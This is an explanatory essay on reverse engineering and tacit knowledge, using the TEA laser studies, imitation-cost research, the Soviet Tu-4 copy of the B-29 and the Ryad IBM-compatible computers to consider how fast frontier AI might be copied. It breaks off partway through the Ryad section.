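# Reverse engineering and its limits: what past attempts to copy complex technology suggest about frontier AI

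## What it takes to copy a complex technology

Reverse engineering means examining a finished product to work out how it was designed and built, then making the same thing or something equivalent. Companies do it to their rivals' products, often legally. Governments do it too, mostly to weapons and to machines that an army or an economy depends on. The leader is the party that first has a capability, the follower is the party trying to reproduce it, and the lag is the time between the leader showing the capability and the follower matching it.

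The time it takes to copy a complex technology varies widely. Soviet engineers copied the American B-29 bomber in about two years, while Chinese firms have worked for decades on the most advanced lithography machines, which print the patterns on computer chips, and still trail the leader. Copying one generation of a technology may not make a follower any better able to design the next.

Artificial intelligence has revived interest in past attempts to copy complex technology. A few companies build the frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, and governments trying to protect or close a lead have to guess how long copying will take. A rival can often use the leader's model and see what it does, but not how its makers trained it. Past copiers of other technologies were in roughly the same position.

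### What a copier starts with

Someone copying a complex technology may have access to the finished object, the documents used to make it, or the people who made it, or may know only that someone has made it. Most projects have some combination of these, which changes as the work goes on.

Engineers who have a captured aircraft or a purchased machine can measure every part, analyse the materials and compare their own version with one that works. They may still learn little about how the factory made it, because the order of the production steps, the temperature of a furnace or the number of parts thrown away for each good one may leave no mark on the product. *Innovation Beyond Patents* (Henry and Ruiz-Aliseda, 2012) also points out that many innovators never patent and instead invest in making their products hard to reverse-engineer.

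Firms have long treated the way they make a product as a separate secret from the product itself. Mansfield (1984), in *R&D and Innovation*, reported how major American chemical firms expected to serve foreign markets with the results of their 1974 research projects. They expected to export in 83 per cent of cases where the aim was an entirely new process, but in only 4 per cent where it was an entirely new product. The firms were willing to make new products abroad, but they preferred to keep new processes at home and export the output, because once a process had leaked they would struggle to find out whether a foreign firm was using it illegally.

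Drawings and specifications can supply some of the information a copier cannot get from the object itself, such as tolerances, recipes and test procedures. People who worked on the original can supply more, because they can answer questions the copier did not know to ask until something went wrong.

Even the bare knowledge that a technology is possible helps a copier. A leader has to spend money before anyone knows whether the idea will work, and some of that money goes to approaches that fail. A follower knows that at least one approach works, can justify the expense to funders, and may be able to guess the approach from what the leader's version does.

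### Knowledge that does not travel on paper

These differences stem from the distinction between explicit and tacit knowledge. Explicit knowledge is what people can write down and pass on in documents, drawings or files. Tacit knowledge is skill and judgement that people learn by doing or by working beside others, and that documents do not fully capture. The idea that scientists rely on tacit knowledge came from Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist turned philosopher, who held that we can know more than we can tell. The usual example is riding a bicycle, since a skilled rider cannot write instructions that would let a beginner ride at the first attempt.

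*The TEA Set* (1974), by the sociologist Harry Collins, showed how much this can matter inside a laboratory. It studied a new kind of gas laser, the transversely excited atmospheric pressure (TEA) laser. Its makers had to send an even electrical discharge through carbon dioxide at full atmospheric pressure, where a discharge normally collapses into an arc. A Canadian defence laboratory first managed this in early 1968 but kept it secret until announcing it in 1970. Most British scientists heard of it from a short note in *New Scientist*.

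By the summer of 1971 Collins had found seven British laboratories that had built such a laser or were trying to, and he interviewed people at all of them. He later visited the North American laboratories where the technique originated. Nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, though several had tried and much had been published by then. A member of the Canadian laboratory told him that a published article always proves you have done the thing but is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it".

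The laboratories learned through visits, telephone calls and exchanges of staff. Four of the twelve transfers of know-how that Collins traced involved someone moving temporarily, for example as a student or visiting fellow. Every laboratory that successfully taught another already had a working laser. Collins heard of two attempts to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built one himself, and both failed.

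Secrecy and rivalry explain some of the failures, since some scientists answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing. The more interesting failures happened when the source laboratory was willing to help, because the original builders did not know which details mattered. One British group made what it thought was an exact copy of a working laser, could not get it to run, and gave up. In another case, the source laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the machining had to be very precise. One laboratory found the machining impossible. Another filed the electrodes roughly to shape from templates, an American laboratory used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins put the loss from that misunderstanding at perhaps six months and £2,000, on a device that cost between £500 and £2,000 to build.

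The case is useful partly because the price was low. Most of the money went on mirrors and on instruments that any laser laboratory would own, and someone who had already built the simpler version could make another in a few days. Cost and a lack of suppliers therefore cannot explain much of the difficulty.

It is less clear how far the result generalises. Collins warned that the field he had picked was unusually well suited to his argument. It was new, so few of the scientists had learned the relevant skills in training, and it was experimental, so the skills showed up in visible hardware. He also allowed that a laboratory might reinvent the laser unaided. A British government laboratory and a French one were no more than six months behind the Canadians in building a more advanced version. *Tacit knowledge and realism and constructivism in the writings of Harry Collins* (Pinch, 2013) questions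 the empirical support for some of Collins's claims about tacit knowledge more generally.

The laser is not the only example. Scientists in Russia measured the quality factor of sapphire, which is roughly how long a piece of the crystal keeps ringing after a tap. Western laboratories did not repeat the result until the summer of 1999, some twenty years later. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, attributed at least some of the delay to tacit knowledge of how to make the measurement not being passed on. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi have extended the argument to nuclear weapons.

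Tacit knowledge may also belong to a group more than to any one member. Collins took this view in a later book. According to Taber's (2013) review, one of the book's examples is craft knowledge that sometimes moves between laboratories only when people do. If Collins is right, a follower that hires a single engineer from the leader may learn less than it expects.

### What the copier must already have

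Collins noticed that the number of visits a laser laboratory needed depended partly on the expertise it already had. In *Absorptive Capacity* (1990), Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal defined absorptive capacity as a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside information, take it in and put it to commercial use. They argued that this ability depends largely on what the firm already knows about related matters. Drawing on psychology, they explained that people store new facts by linking them to concepts they already hold. Students who knew Pascal, for example, learned LISP much more effectively than students for whom LISP was their first programming language.

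Firms acquire absorptive capacity partly as a by-product of other work. Those that do their own research make better use of other people's, and those that run their own factories recognise the value of new production methods sooner. Firms can also build it directly by sending staff for advanced training. Cohen and Levinthal add that an organisation's capacity is more than the sum of its employees' abilities, because knowledge has to move from the people who first meet it to the people who can use it. They also argue that a firm that neglects a field early on may shut itself out later, because it lacks the background to follow what others are doing.

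An older argument, by the economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron, seems to point the other way. In essays collected in 1962 as *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective*, he argued that a country that industrialises late has an advantage because it can borrow the best existing technology without paying to develop it. The further behind it starts, the more it can borrow and the faster it may grow once it begins. People often call this "the advantage of backwardness". But he also thought that latecomers needed substitutes for what they lacked, such as investment banks in Germany or the state in Russia, and that they often chose the most modern machinery because skilled and disciplined workers were scarce.

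Gerschenkron describes what a follower stands to gain, and Cohen and Levinthal describe what it needs to realize that gain, so the two ideas conflict less than they seem to. In manufacturing, a follower also needs an industrial base of suppliers, materials, machine tools and trained workers. A team may understand a jet engine completely and still be unable to build one because nobody in the country casts the turbine blades.

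### What copying costs

Imitation cost is what a follower spends to reproduce a product, often given as a share of what the leader spent. In 1981, Edwin Mansfield, Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner published data on imitation costs for 48 new products from firms in the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries. Rivals had already imitated 34 of the products, so those figures are based on experience. For the other 14, the innovating firms estimated what an imitator would have to spend.

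Mansfield reported in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* that, on average, the imitator spent about 65 per cent as much as the innovator and took about 70 per cent as long. The saving is smaller than the word "copying" suggests, partly because the researchers counted everything from applied research through prototypes, plant and equipment to the start of manufacturing and marketing. An imitator can skip some of the research but still has to pay for a factory.

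The ratios also varied widely around these averages. For about half the products the cost ratio was either below 0.40 or above 0.90, and for about half the time ratio was either below 0.40 or above 1.00. About one product in seven cost at least as much to imitate as it had cost to invent, even though the imitations were no better than the originals. Often the innovator had more know-how, built up through long experience with related products and processes, which patents do not disclose and which rivals, like the laser builders, could not easily get.

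Patents gave limited protection against imitation. The firms' median estimate was that a patent raised the cost of imitating a product by 11 per cent, though for prescription drugs it was about 30 per cent. Within four years of launch, rivals had imitated 60 per cent of the successful patented products. For two of the unpatented products, a patent would have made imitation cheaper and faster, because the innovator would have had to disclose what it was keeping secret.

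These figures are a poor guide to very large systems. The researchers drew the products more or less at random from those that major firms in the north-eastern United States had recently introduced, so the sample is unlikely to include anything like a strategic bomber or a chip-making machine. The typical imitator was presumably an established competitor that could buy from much the same suppliers as the innovator, so its absorptive capacity and industrial base were largely in place before the measurement began. Imitators also worked legally in an open market, where they could usually buy the product they wanted to copy, which a follower under embargo cannot count on. The study also provides little evidence about failed attempts, since most of its cases are products that somebody did imitate.

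Even a large survey reveals little about what it takes to copy very large systems. In *Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development*, Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (1987) asked 650 research managers in 130 lines of business, among other things, how much it cost and how long it took to imitate a rival's innovation. They asked about major and typical innovations separately, but in both cases they wanted the usual experience of a whole industry rather than the history of a particular product, so a single extreme project would hardly show in the results. They described their data as informed opinion rather than measurement, and managers within the same industry gave substantially different answers. Evidence about very large systems has to come from individual histories, where the claim that growing complexity has made copying harder is still disputed.

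### Five questions for comparing cases

Past attempts to copy complex technology are hard to compare because the politics, espionage and engineering differ in each case. Asking the same questions about each one helps.

1. What did the copier hold? The answer may be an object, documents, people, the bare knowledge that the thing was possible, or several of these at different dates.
2. Could the copier see from the object how to make it? A riveted airframe is open to inspection in a way that a chemical process is not.
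3. Which inputs and industries were missing? A follower may have to create a whole supplier industry before it can make one faithful part, and that can take longer than understanding the design.
4. How fast did the original move on? A perfect copy of a product that the leader has since replaced may be worth little. Earlier studies of aircraft and semiconductors, which Levin and colleagues cite, found that firms there protected their returns mainly through lead time and through the learning curve, the fall in costs as a producer gains experience.
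5. Could the copier then design a successor?

The last question is the hardest to answer in advance, because the ideas above support two different predictions. If research and manufacturing build absorptive capacity as a by-product, then a demanding copy should train the engineers who make it and leave them better able to design something of their own. But a firm or ministry that copies instead of doing its own research may neglect the skills that a new design requires and, by Cohen and Levinthal's argument, may later be unable to catch up in that field. The outcome probably depends on how much of the original the copier had to work out for itself.

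## The Tu-4: copying the B-29 bomber in two years

The Boeing B-29 Superfortress was the most advanced bomber of the Second World War and the heaviest built up to that time. Its crew sat in pressurised compartments and aimed most of its guns by remote control. Estimates of the programme's total cost vary, but the usual figure is about $3 billion, more than the Manhattan Project, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Carbon Copy Bomber* (2009). On 3 August 1947, three years after the B-29 first went into combat, the Soviet air force flew three bombers over Moscow that appeared identical to it.

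Soviet leaders had wanted such an aircraft for some time. By the spring of 1945 their air force had as many as 15,000 operational aircraft, but almost all were for supporting ground forces. Smithsonian magazine's *Made in the U.S.S.R.* estimates that it had only 32 serviceable four-engined bombers, all of an outdated and unreliable type. Moscow asked three times for heavy bombers under Lend-Lease, the American programme that supplied arms to allies. Washington refused each time, though it sent medium bombers, fighters and transports.

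### The aircraft that landed near Vladivostok

In the summer of 1944, American B-29s were flying from China against Japanese targets, and crews that could not get back to base could sometimes reach Soviet territory. Captain Howard Jarrell landed the first, *Ramp Tramp*, at Vladivostok on 29 July after a raid on Manchuria, though *Tupolev* (Duffy and Kandalov, 1996) gives the date as 7 July. A second B-29 crashed in August, and two more, the *General H. H. Arnold Special* and the *Ding Hao*, landed safely in November.

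The Soviet Union was at war with Germany but still neutral towards Japan, so it interned the crews and aircraft. It later let the crews leave quietly through Iran but kept the bombers. Washington made no concerted effort to get them back, because it valued good relations with Moscow more.

Soviet engineers therefore had three flyable B-29s and the wreck of a fourth, as well as manuals found on board. Soviet intelligence had already collected other manuals, along with photographs and stolen technical material. The Federation of American Scientists' page *Tu-4 BULL* reports a post-war defector's claim that Moscow had held partial sets of B-29 blueprints since 1943. But the engineers had no one who had helped to design or build the aircraft.

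The Soviet navy had charge of the bombers at first because they had landed at one of its bases. Semyon Reidel, a test pilot who knew some English, went through one of them, *Ramp Tramp*, with a dictionary, relabelled its switches and flew it in January 1945. Admiral Kuznetsov, the navy's commander, sent Moscow an enthusiastic report on the alloys, engines, radar and gun controls, which Soviet industry could not make.

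### Why Stalin dropped Samolet 64

By 1945 the Soviet Union was already designing its own four-engined heavy bomber, Samolet 64 ("Aircraft 64"), which was meant to carry 4,000 kg of bombs over 6,500 km. Andrei Tupolev, the country's best-known aircraft designer, led the work. He had pushed Soviet industry into building all-metal aircraft in the 1920s. The police arrested him in 1937 on an absurd charge of selling a design to the Germans, and he designed the Tu-2 medium bomber as a prisoner before he was freed.

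Stalin was unhappy with the Samolet 64 bomber project, which was behind schedule and lacked essential bombing and navigation equipment. Soviet commanders did not expect a long-range bomber of their own to enter service until the early 1950s, according to *An American in Moscow*, an article from Ingenium, Canada's national science museums. On 22 June 1945 Stalin cancelled Samolet 64 and ordered Tupolev to copy the B-29 exactly. The suggestion reputedly came from Air Marshal Golovanov, who was to head the new bomber force.

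Tupolev thought copying the B-29 was foolhardy. He believed his own design could beat it on range and payload, and he did not want to copy a foreigner's work. This account comes from Leonid Kerber, a radio and instrument specialist who worked with Tupolev for years and later wrote an unofficial biography of him. When Tupolev told Stalin that a duplicate would take at least three years, Stalin replied that the first examples had to fly in the air parade of August 1947.

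Stalin's insistence on an exact copy made engineering sense. The parts of an aircraft depend on each other, so a heavier pump may need a stronger bracket, which may need a different frame behind it. If engineers could change one part, they would soon have to change others, and each change would bring more calculation and argument. An exact copy avoided this because the B-29's parts already worked together. Any supplier who thought a requirement impossible could also look at an American part that met it.

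### Dividing up the bomber

Tupolev first inspected the aircraft on the night of 10 July 1945. Of the three intact bombers, he had his team dismantle the *General H. H. Arnold Special*, keep the *Ding Hao* on the ground as a reference, and continue flying *Ramp Tramp* to measure its performance and train crews.

Technicians dismantled the B-29 in the only hangar at Moscow's Central Airfield that was big enough, reversing the order in which Boeing had assembled it. They numbered, weighed, measured, photographed and described each component, and analysts worked out what it was made of. Each component then went to a design team responsible for reproducing it, and about a thousand draftsmen turned the measurements into drawings.

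Factories across the country received the drawings and sent back samples. At regular meetings, Tupolev's team compared the weight and test results of each sample with those of the American original. According to Duffy and Kandalov, the factory very often had to try again. Because the team had the original, it could check each valve or instrument separately, so hundreds of suppliers could work at once without waiting for a complete aircraft to fly.

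Those suppliers belonged to many ministries, and Tupolev could not give all of them orders. He asked Anastas Mikoyan, deputy chairman of the Council of Ministers, to make one senior official in each ministry responsible for deliveries. Anyone who missed a deadline would have to explain it to Lavrenti Beria, who ran the project for Stalin and had headed the secret police. An engineer named Sklyanskiy wrote four cards for every part on order, one each for Tupolev, the aviation ministry, the ministry supplying the part and the factory making it. The design bureau displayed the components on two floors, with the manager's name beside each and telephone lines to the factories.

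The usual figures for the Tu-4 project are 105,000 parts, 40,000 drawings and more than 900 factories, institutes and other organisations. Smithsonian magazine and CBS News' *Piece By Piece* both give these figures, but they count as one source because CBS was reporting on the research behind the magazine's article. Some later accounts give 105,000 as the number of drawings, probably by mixing up the two figures. Air & Space Forces Magazine gives only rough magnitudes: thousands of pieces and drawings, scores of design bureaus, dozens of institutes and hundreds of factories. The 105,000 presumably refers to separate part designs, since a riveted bomber would have far more individual pieces.

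### One-sixteenth of an inch

Boeing measured in inches, while Soviet industry used millimetres. The B-29's standard skin was aluminium sheet 1/16 inch (1.5875 mm) thick, which Soviet mills could not produce. Even a fraction of a millimetre's difference in thickness changed the aircraft's weight and strength, by different amounts.

Suppose an engineer had to choose between sheets 1.5 mm and 1.8 mm thick. The table compares 100 square metres of skin at each thickness, assuming the same alloy with a typical density of 2.78 grams per cubic centimetre. A sheet's strength in tension rises in proportion to its thickness. But a thin panel under compression buckles long before the metal itself gives way, and the load at which a flat panel buckles rises with the cube of its thickness.

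| Thickness | Weight of 100 m² | Strength in tension | Buckling load |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5875 mm (original) | 441 kg | 100% | 100% |
| 1.5 mm | 417 kg | 94% | 84% |
| 1.8 mm | 500 kg | 113% | 146% |

For every 100 square metres of skin, the thinner sheet saves 24 kg, but a panel in compression loses a sixth of its buckling strength. The thicker sheet is much stronger than it needs to be and adds 59 kg. The finished Tu-4 weighed only about one per cent more than the B-29, or around 350 kg on an empty weight of some 35 tonnes. Using the thicker sheet for 600 square metres of skin would have added that much by itself.

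Engineers could not apply one rule to every panel, because different parts of an aircraft carry different loads. In level flight the wing bends upwards, which compresses its upper skin and stretches its lower skin. The skin of the pressurised cabin also has to hold in the air, and the 1.5 mm sheet would raise the stress from that pressure by about 6 per cent. Engineers had to work out what each panel did before choosing a thicker or thinner sheet. Their choice also changed how much load passed into the ribs and stringers underneath, so they had to check those too.

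In the end Tupolev used skins between 0.8 and 1.8 mm thick, and parts of the structure were stronger than Boeing's. The engineers faced a similar choice with electrical wiring. A wire 10 per cent thinner than the original weighs 19 per cent less but has 23 per cent more resistance, so it loses more power and runs hotter.

Accounts conflict on how far the Soviet engineers converted the B-29's measurements to metric. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that they converted the measurements on every drawing. Duffy and Kandalov write that Tupolev had no time for conversion and kept the American system, and that Soviet craftsmen in several industries went on using imperial measurements for more than twenty years. Both accounts may be partly right, because a machinist can cut a fitting to a size given in either system, but sheet metal comes only in the thicknesses that the mill rolls.

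The metal was also difficult to copy, because measuring a sheet shows its thickness but not its composition or how it was treated to make it strong. Analysts had to identify the American materials, and Soviet plants then had to change their usual methods to produce equivalents.

### Engines, guns and tyres

Tupolev's team used a Soviet engine in the Tu-4 instead of copying the B-29's. The B-29's Wright R-3350 produced 2,200 horsepower, and Arkady Shvetsov's ASh-73TK, which powered the Tu-4, produced 2,300. By luck, Soviet industry had already spent years working on engines of this kind.

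In the 1930s Soviet factories began building the R-1820, a nine-cylinder Wright engine, under licence. They started with kits from the United States, moved on to metric components and eventually made nearly 14,000 engines. Shvetsov's bureau then tried to develop the design into a much larger 18-cylinder engine. The connecting rods cracked in the first version, in 1938. The next version passed its official tests in 1942, but no factory had the capacity to build it during the war. By 1945 Shvetsov had an engine close to the one the bomber needed, because Wright had enlarged its own designs in much the same way.

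Some accounts call Shvetsov's engine a clone, and others a Soviet design. His bureau developed the basic engine from what it had learned from Wright, and the Tu-4 version added copies of B-29 equipment, including the turbochargers and heat-resistant bearings. The two-year schedule leaves out about a decade of learning, most of which the Soviet Union had done before the first B-29 landed. Wright had also been willing to teach, and a licence brings drawings, production methods and often contact with the original engineers.

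Soviet engineers had also built some of the world's largest bombers in the 1930s, and Lend-Lease had given them American aircraft to fly and maintain. Tupolev's deputy on the project, Dmitry Markov, had earlier adapted an American Vultee design for Soviet use. In Cohen and Levinthal's terms, Soviet engineers had plenty of absorptive capacity in airframes and engines.

Soviet engineers had much less to build on in electronics, yet the gun controls were among their best results. Large openings for guns would have let the air out of the B-29's pressurised fuselage, so its gunners sat at sights behind transparent domes and fired remote turrets. Analogue computers made by General Electric aimed the guns, and a gunner could take control of any turret he was able to aim. To Tupolev's amazement, a team under I. I. Toropov reproduced this system, which Western observers had thought far beyond Soviet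 industry. The Tu-4 fired 23 mm cannon in place of the American machine guns.

This success is harder to explain by past experience. Part of the reason may be that a 1940s analogue computer, though intricate, was made of motors, switches and circuits that an engineer could take apart, trace and test.

Rubber and plastics were harder to work out by inspection, and the Soviet industries that made them had to change their methods. The landing gear needed bigger tyres than any Soviet plant could make, so Moscow sent agents abroad to buy them as war surplus. Western aviation experts who had dismissed reports of a Soviet B-29 were astonished to learn in 1946 that the Soviet government had tried to buy B-29 wheels, tyres and brakes.

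In a few places an exact copy made no sense. The B-29 carried a device that answered radar signals so that its own side could recognise it, and a Soviet bomber needed one that worked with Soviet radar. Only one of the three intact aircraft had de-icing equipment. The B-29's short-wave radio was older than the one in the B-25s supplied under Lend-Lease, and the radio industry was willing to copy the newer set. Air force officials agreed that the newer set was better but, because of Stalin's order, would not formally approve it. They instead accepted the design bureau's written promise that it would meet all requirements.

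### How long it took

The first Tu-4 left the factory at Kazan on 28 February 1947, and Nikolai Rybko made the first flight on 19 May, nearly 23 months after Stalin's order. Western observers at the August parade at first took the three bombers for the interned B-29s. When a fourth aircraft appeared, a passenger version called the Tu-70, they realized that the Soviets were building their own. Tupolev had built the Tu-70 partly from pieces of a dismantled American B-29, the *General H. H. Arnold Special*.

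The well-known two years run from the order to the Tu-4's first flight. The B-29 had first flown almost five years earlier, in September 1942. It went into combat in June 1944, about five years before the Tu-4 became fully operational in mid-1949, according to Ingenium.

After 1947, Soviet engineers spent some of their time fixing faults. Engines overheated, propellers ran out of control, and landing gear and de-icing equipment often failed. On one early flight an engine caught fire, and nine of the eleven crew baled out before the fire died and the pilot landed safely. The B-29 had also had engine fires, and the interned aircraft came from early production, before Boeing had fixed all its problems. Someone who copies a single example gets the design as it was when that example was built, while the original maker keeps improving it. By the time the Tu-4 was in service, Boeing had moved on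 to the B-50, an improved version of the same bomber.

Soviet factories had built 847 Tu-4s when production ended in 1952, according to the Russian figures that FAS cites. CBS gives 850, Ingenium about 1,000, and Western estimates at the time were as high as 1,300 in service by 1954. The United States built nearly 4,000 B-29s.

None of these accounts gives the cost of the Soviet programme, so that cost cannot be compared with Mansfield's figures on imitation. Air & Space Forces Magazine says only that it was the most expensive aviation project the Soviet Union had undertaken. Even if the Soviet cost were known, dividing it by the $3 billion American figure would be misleading, because the American figure covers new plants and many more aircraft.

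### How exact was the copy?

Some stories of absurdly literal copying in the Tu-4 are true. Tupolev's team reproduced a repair patch on the fuselage and matched the interior paint exactly. Other stories are exaggerated, such as the rumour that the team copied flak damage to the wings.

Kerber told the historian Von Hardesty in 1991 that copying the visible details offered protection. An inspector from Beria's police who compared the two aircraft would see the same patch and the same paint, and would find it harder to accuse anyone of disobeying Stalin. Meanwhile, Tupolev changed the engine, the skin thickness, the hydraulic pressure and the guns. Kerber called the result an "analog" of the B-29.

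This version calls for some caution because Kerber was devoted to Tupolev, and Andrei Kandalov, who co-wrote the other detailed account, was a senior deputy in the same bureau for years. Both had reason to stress Tupolev's cunning. Air & Space Forces Magazine puts more weight on his strictness with suppliers who tried to slip in their own products or methods. But the physical differences between the Tu-4 and the B-29 do not depend on anyone's memory, and they are too large for the Tu-4 to be a literal copy. Soviet engineers kept Boeing's layout, structure and most of its systems, but worked out for themselves how to make them from the materials they had.

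### Did copying help or hold back Soviet aviation?

There is a strong case that copying the B-29 helped Soviet industry. Soviet factories had been good at building simple aircraft in huge numbers with largely unskilled workers, but poor at keeping up quality on complicated ones. The Tu-4 forced them to do so. Thousands of workers learned new skills, and plants began making alloys, plastics, instruments and electronics for the first time. Sergei Korolev later used the Tu-4 project's system of responsible officials in the Soviet space programme. Hardesty concluded in Smithsonian magazine that Soviet aviation remained technologically inferior but now had a foundation for more sophisticated work.

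Tupolev's bureau went on to design successors to the Tu-4. The Tu-80, a larger version with more range, flew in December 1949. The Tu-85 followed in January 1951, more than 50% heavier than the B-29 and with nearly twice the range. No one developed the B-29 layout further, and the bureau built only two Tu-85s before the government chose a faster turboprop bomber, the Tu-95. Engineers tested the Tu-95's engine on a converted Tu-4.

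It is less certain how much of this came from the copying. Tupolev had been designing large metal aircraft for two decades before 1945 and would presumably have designed more without the B-29. The jet-powered Tu-16, which began replacing the Tu-4 in 1954, had swept wings and little in common with the B-29's airframe. Tupolev's bureau probably benefited less from the B-29's shape than from having suppliers who could now meet the bureau's specifications.

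An alternative to copying the B-29 was Tupolev's own design, Samolet 64. On paper it was better than the Tu-4, which carried 3,000 kg over 5,400 km. But aircraft tend to perform worse once built than on paper, and Samolet 64 was already short of bombing and navigation equipment. Its main obstacle was the backward supply industry that the Tu-4 programme had to modernise, which Tupolev would have faced whichever bomber he built. Stalin might have mobilised 900 organisations behind a Soviet design instead, but they would have been working to a specification that was still changing, with no finished parts to compare theirs against.

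A stronger criticism is that the effort produced a piston-engined bomber just as jet fighters were arriving. American B-29s suffered heavy losses in the Korean War, which began in June 1950, about a year after the Tu-4 became fully operational. Many of those losses were to the Soviet-built MiG-15, so Soviet industry had helped make the Tu-4 obsolete. But Samolet 64, the alternative, was also piston-engined, and if it had entered service in the early 1950s as forecast, it would already have been out of date. The MiG-15 also suggests that the bomber programme had not taken too many engineers away from jet fighters.

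The Tu-4 was militarily useful in the meantime. It could reach targets in Europe, the Near East and Japan, and in October 1951 one dropped a Soviet atomic bomb in a test. The bomber could have reached Chicago or New York only on a one-way flight, but that was enough to alarm the United States and Canada, which spent heavily on radar chains, interceptors and anti-aircraft missiles. So the copy was probably worth more to Moscow than its performance alone would suggest.

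Factory staff on the Tu-4 worked 12 to 14 hours a day, seven days a week, and in the most critical phases some had one day off a month. Stalin removed the wartime head of the aviation industry and the commander of the air force, accusing them of sabotage for failing to provide a long-range bomber. Fear probably sped up deliveries, but it also made engineers spend time defending sensible changes, as with the radio, and gave them a reason to copy a patch that served no purpose.

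Copying the B-29 seems to have given the Soviet Union a large bomber and the industry to build it perhaps a few years sooner. There is little evidence that it delayed Soviet aviation. The gain came largely because Soviet engineers could not simply copy the plane. They had to work out why Boeing had made a panel a certain thickness before they could choose a different thickness, and in doing so they learned much more about large bombers than the drawings alone could have taught them.

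## Soviet-bloc copies of IBM mainframes

In 1969 the Soviet Union and five East European allies agreed to build a family of computers that could run software written for IBM, the American company that dominated the computer industry. They named it the Unified System, or ES from its Russian initials, though many people kept using an earlier name, Ryad ("row" or "series"). The Soviet Union had previously copied the American B-29 bomber part by part to make the Tu-4. For the ES, engineers copied the rules by which programs work with an IBM computer but designed most of the hardware themselves.

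### One instruction set for many machines

In the early 1960s most new computer models had their own instruction set, the list of basic commands a machine can carry out. A program written for one model usually would not run on another, so a customer who bought a bigger machine often had to pay for the same software twice. In 1964 IBM announced System/360, a range of small to large computers that shared one instruction set and stored data in the same formats. IBM called this common specification the architecture. It fixes the result of every instruction but lets engineers choose the circuits that produce it.

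Two of the first Ryad models, the ES-1020 and the ES-1030, processed 8 and 32 bits of data at a time, respectively. To add two 32-bit numbers, the ES-1020 worked in four steps, carrying from one to the next, while the ES-1030 needed only one. Both produced the same answer, so the same program could run on either. Most models achieved this compatibility with microprograms, which are stored sequences of simpler steps that the hardware runs to carry out each instruction.

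IBM's mainframes appealed to copiers mainly because IBM had to publish the rules for programming them so that its customers could write software. Vladimir Levin, the engineer who led the Soviet pilot project, recalls in the Russian Virtual Computer Museum's *An Essay on forming the Unified System of Electronic Computers* that Soviet bookshops sold translated IBM manuals. Patents were no obstacle either. Victor Przhijalkovskiy, the programme's chief designer from 1977 to 1990, points out in the museum's *Historic Review on the ES Computers Family* that a patent can cover a particular circuit but not an architecture.

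Soviet computing also badly needed a standard. By the late 1960s, 26 institutes and design bureaus were developing computers and related equipment, and more than thirty plants were making them, with no common rules for hardware or software. The BESM-6, the fastest Soviet machine, grouped data in units of six bits and the Minsk-32 in units of seven, while IBM used eight. In 1969 the mathematician Anatoly Dorodnitsyn, who advised the government on computing, told officials that the country's software was at about the American level of 1960. IBM's architecture also saved memory, which was expensive. Researchers at Moscow's Institute of Applied Mathematics found that IBM programs used between a third and two-thirds as much memory as similar programs for the BESM-6.

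### Choosing IBM

The state plan for 1966 ordered the radio industry ministry, which made most Soviet computers, to design a series of compatible computers with speeds from 10,000 to a million operations per second. Mikhail Sulim, head of the ministry's computer department, had pushed for the series. The ministry first gave the work to the Moscow institute run by Sergei Lebedev, who had designed the BESM-6. Soviet designers already had experience. Goodman's *Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer* lists the Soviet Union among the few countries that had built a working electronic digital computer by the early 1950s.

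Lebedev's institute answered with a report of about fifty pages that acknowledged the System/360 but doubted its structure and the idea of software compatibility. In comments that Levin requested in 1967, Lebedev explained that he expected large and small computers to solve quite different kinds of problems, so nobody would need to move programs between them. The ministry was not satisfied and decided that his institute had no interest in the series.

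The Ural family, which Bashir Rameev had designed in Penza, was the closest thing to a domestic alternative. Malinovsky (2010), in *Pioneers of Soviet Computing*, says that Rameev described a family of compatible machines a year and a half before IBM published a description of its own family. But the Ural models were only partly compatible with each other, and the fastest managed about 100,000 operations per second. Rameev's staff were also busy getting them into production.

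In January 1967 a commission of the Academy of Sciences and the state committee for science recommended IBM's architecture. According to Malinovsky, the only opponent was Viktor Glushkov, who directed the cybernetics institute in Kiev. That October Glushkov and Rameev warned the ministry that copying IBM would mean "manufacturing 1970s computers using the technical standards of the early 1960s". They wanted a Soviet architecture that borrowed from foreign work without reproducing it. Some officials may have decided earlier to follow IBM. Holland (1974), in *Soviet Cybernetics Review*, reported that a senior Academy official had leaked a plan to follow the System/360 in about 1964, the year IBM announced it.

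Levin's team finished its pilot design, based on the System/360, in the summer of 1967, but the government could still choose a Western partner. Sulim hoped for a French one, since President de Gaulle was distancing France from Washington, but the French produced no workable plan. The British company ICL was a better prospect. It offered documents and training for its System-4, along with joint work on the next generation of machines. In return, it wanted Moscow to buy a batch of its computers.

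In December 1969, ministers, officials and designers met and chose between copying IBM and working with the British company ICL. Rameev took notes, which Malinovsky prints. Sulim said that mastering IBM's operating system, the software that runs a computer's basic functions, would take 2,200 person-years, and that East Germany, already building an IBM-compatible machine, had only part of the documentation. Lebedev favoured ICL. He doubted that IBM's architecture suited very fast machines, and thought Soviet programmers would learn more by working with the British. Dorodnitsyn agreed and said that IBM's system would take at least four years to master. Przhijalkovskiy, who then worked in Minsk, argued for staying with IBM because designers already had documents for 7,000 units and a change would delay them by a year or more. Sergei Krutovskikh, the chief designer, did not trust ICL to share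 its larger machines. Valery Kalmykov, the minister, ruled ICL out and told his staff to ask the East Germans for more help.

Rameev's notes may not be neutral, because he had backed ICL and left the project afterwards, as did Sulim. Levin thinks Malinovsky exaggerates the quarrel. ICL's machines and the similar ones from the German company Siemens were based on a design by the American firm RCA that closely resembled the System/360. By late 1969 the argument was mostly about which Western firm to follow. ICL was offering documents and people who could explain them. IBM's architecture came with much better documents and far more software, but an American embargo prevented access to IBM's staff.

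### What the documents did not supply

The CIA's *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers of the USSR* (1980), the fullest outside assessment of the result, found that the first Ryad models had the same instruction set and data formats as the System/360, but that no Ryad computer exactly reproduced any IBM model. It also found that technical information, both public and proprietary, had helped the designers more than studying IBM hardware. The Tu-4's engineers, by contrast, had worked mainly from the aircraft they were copying. Levin's institute did not get its first System/360, a second-hand one, running until 1971, the year the ES-1020 passed its tests.

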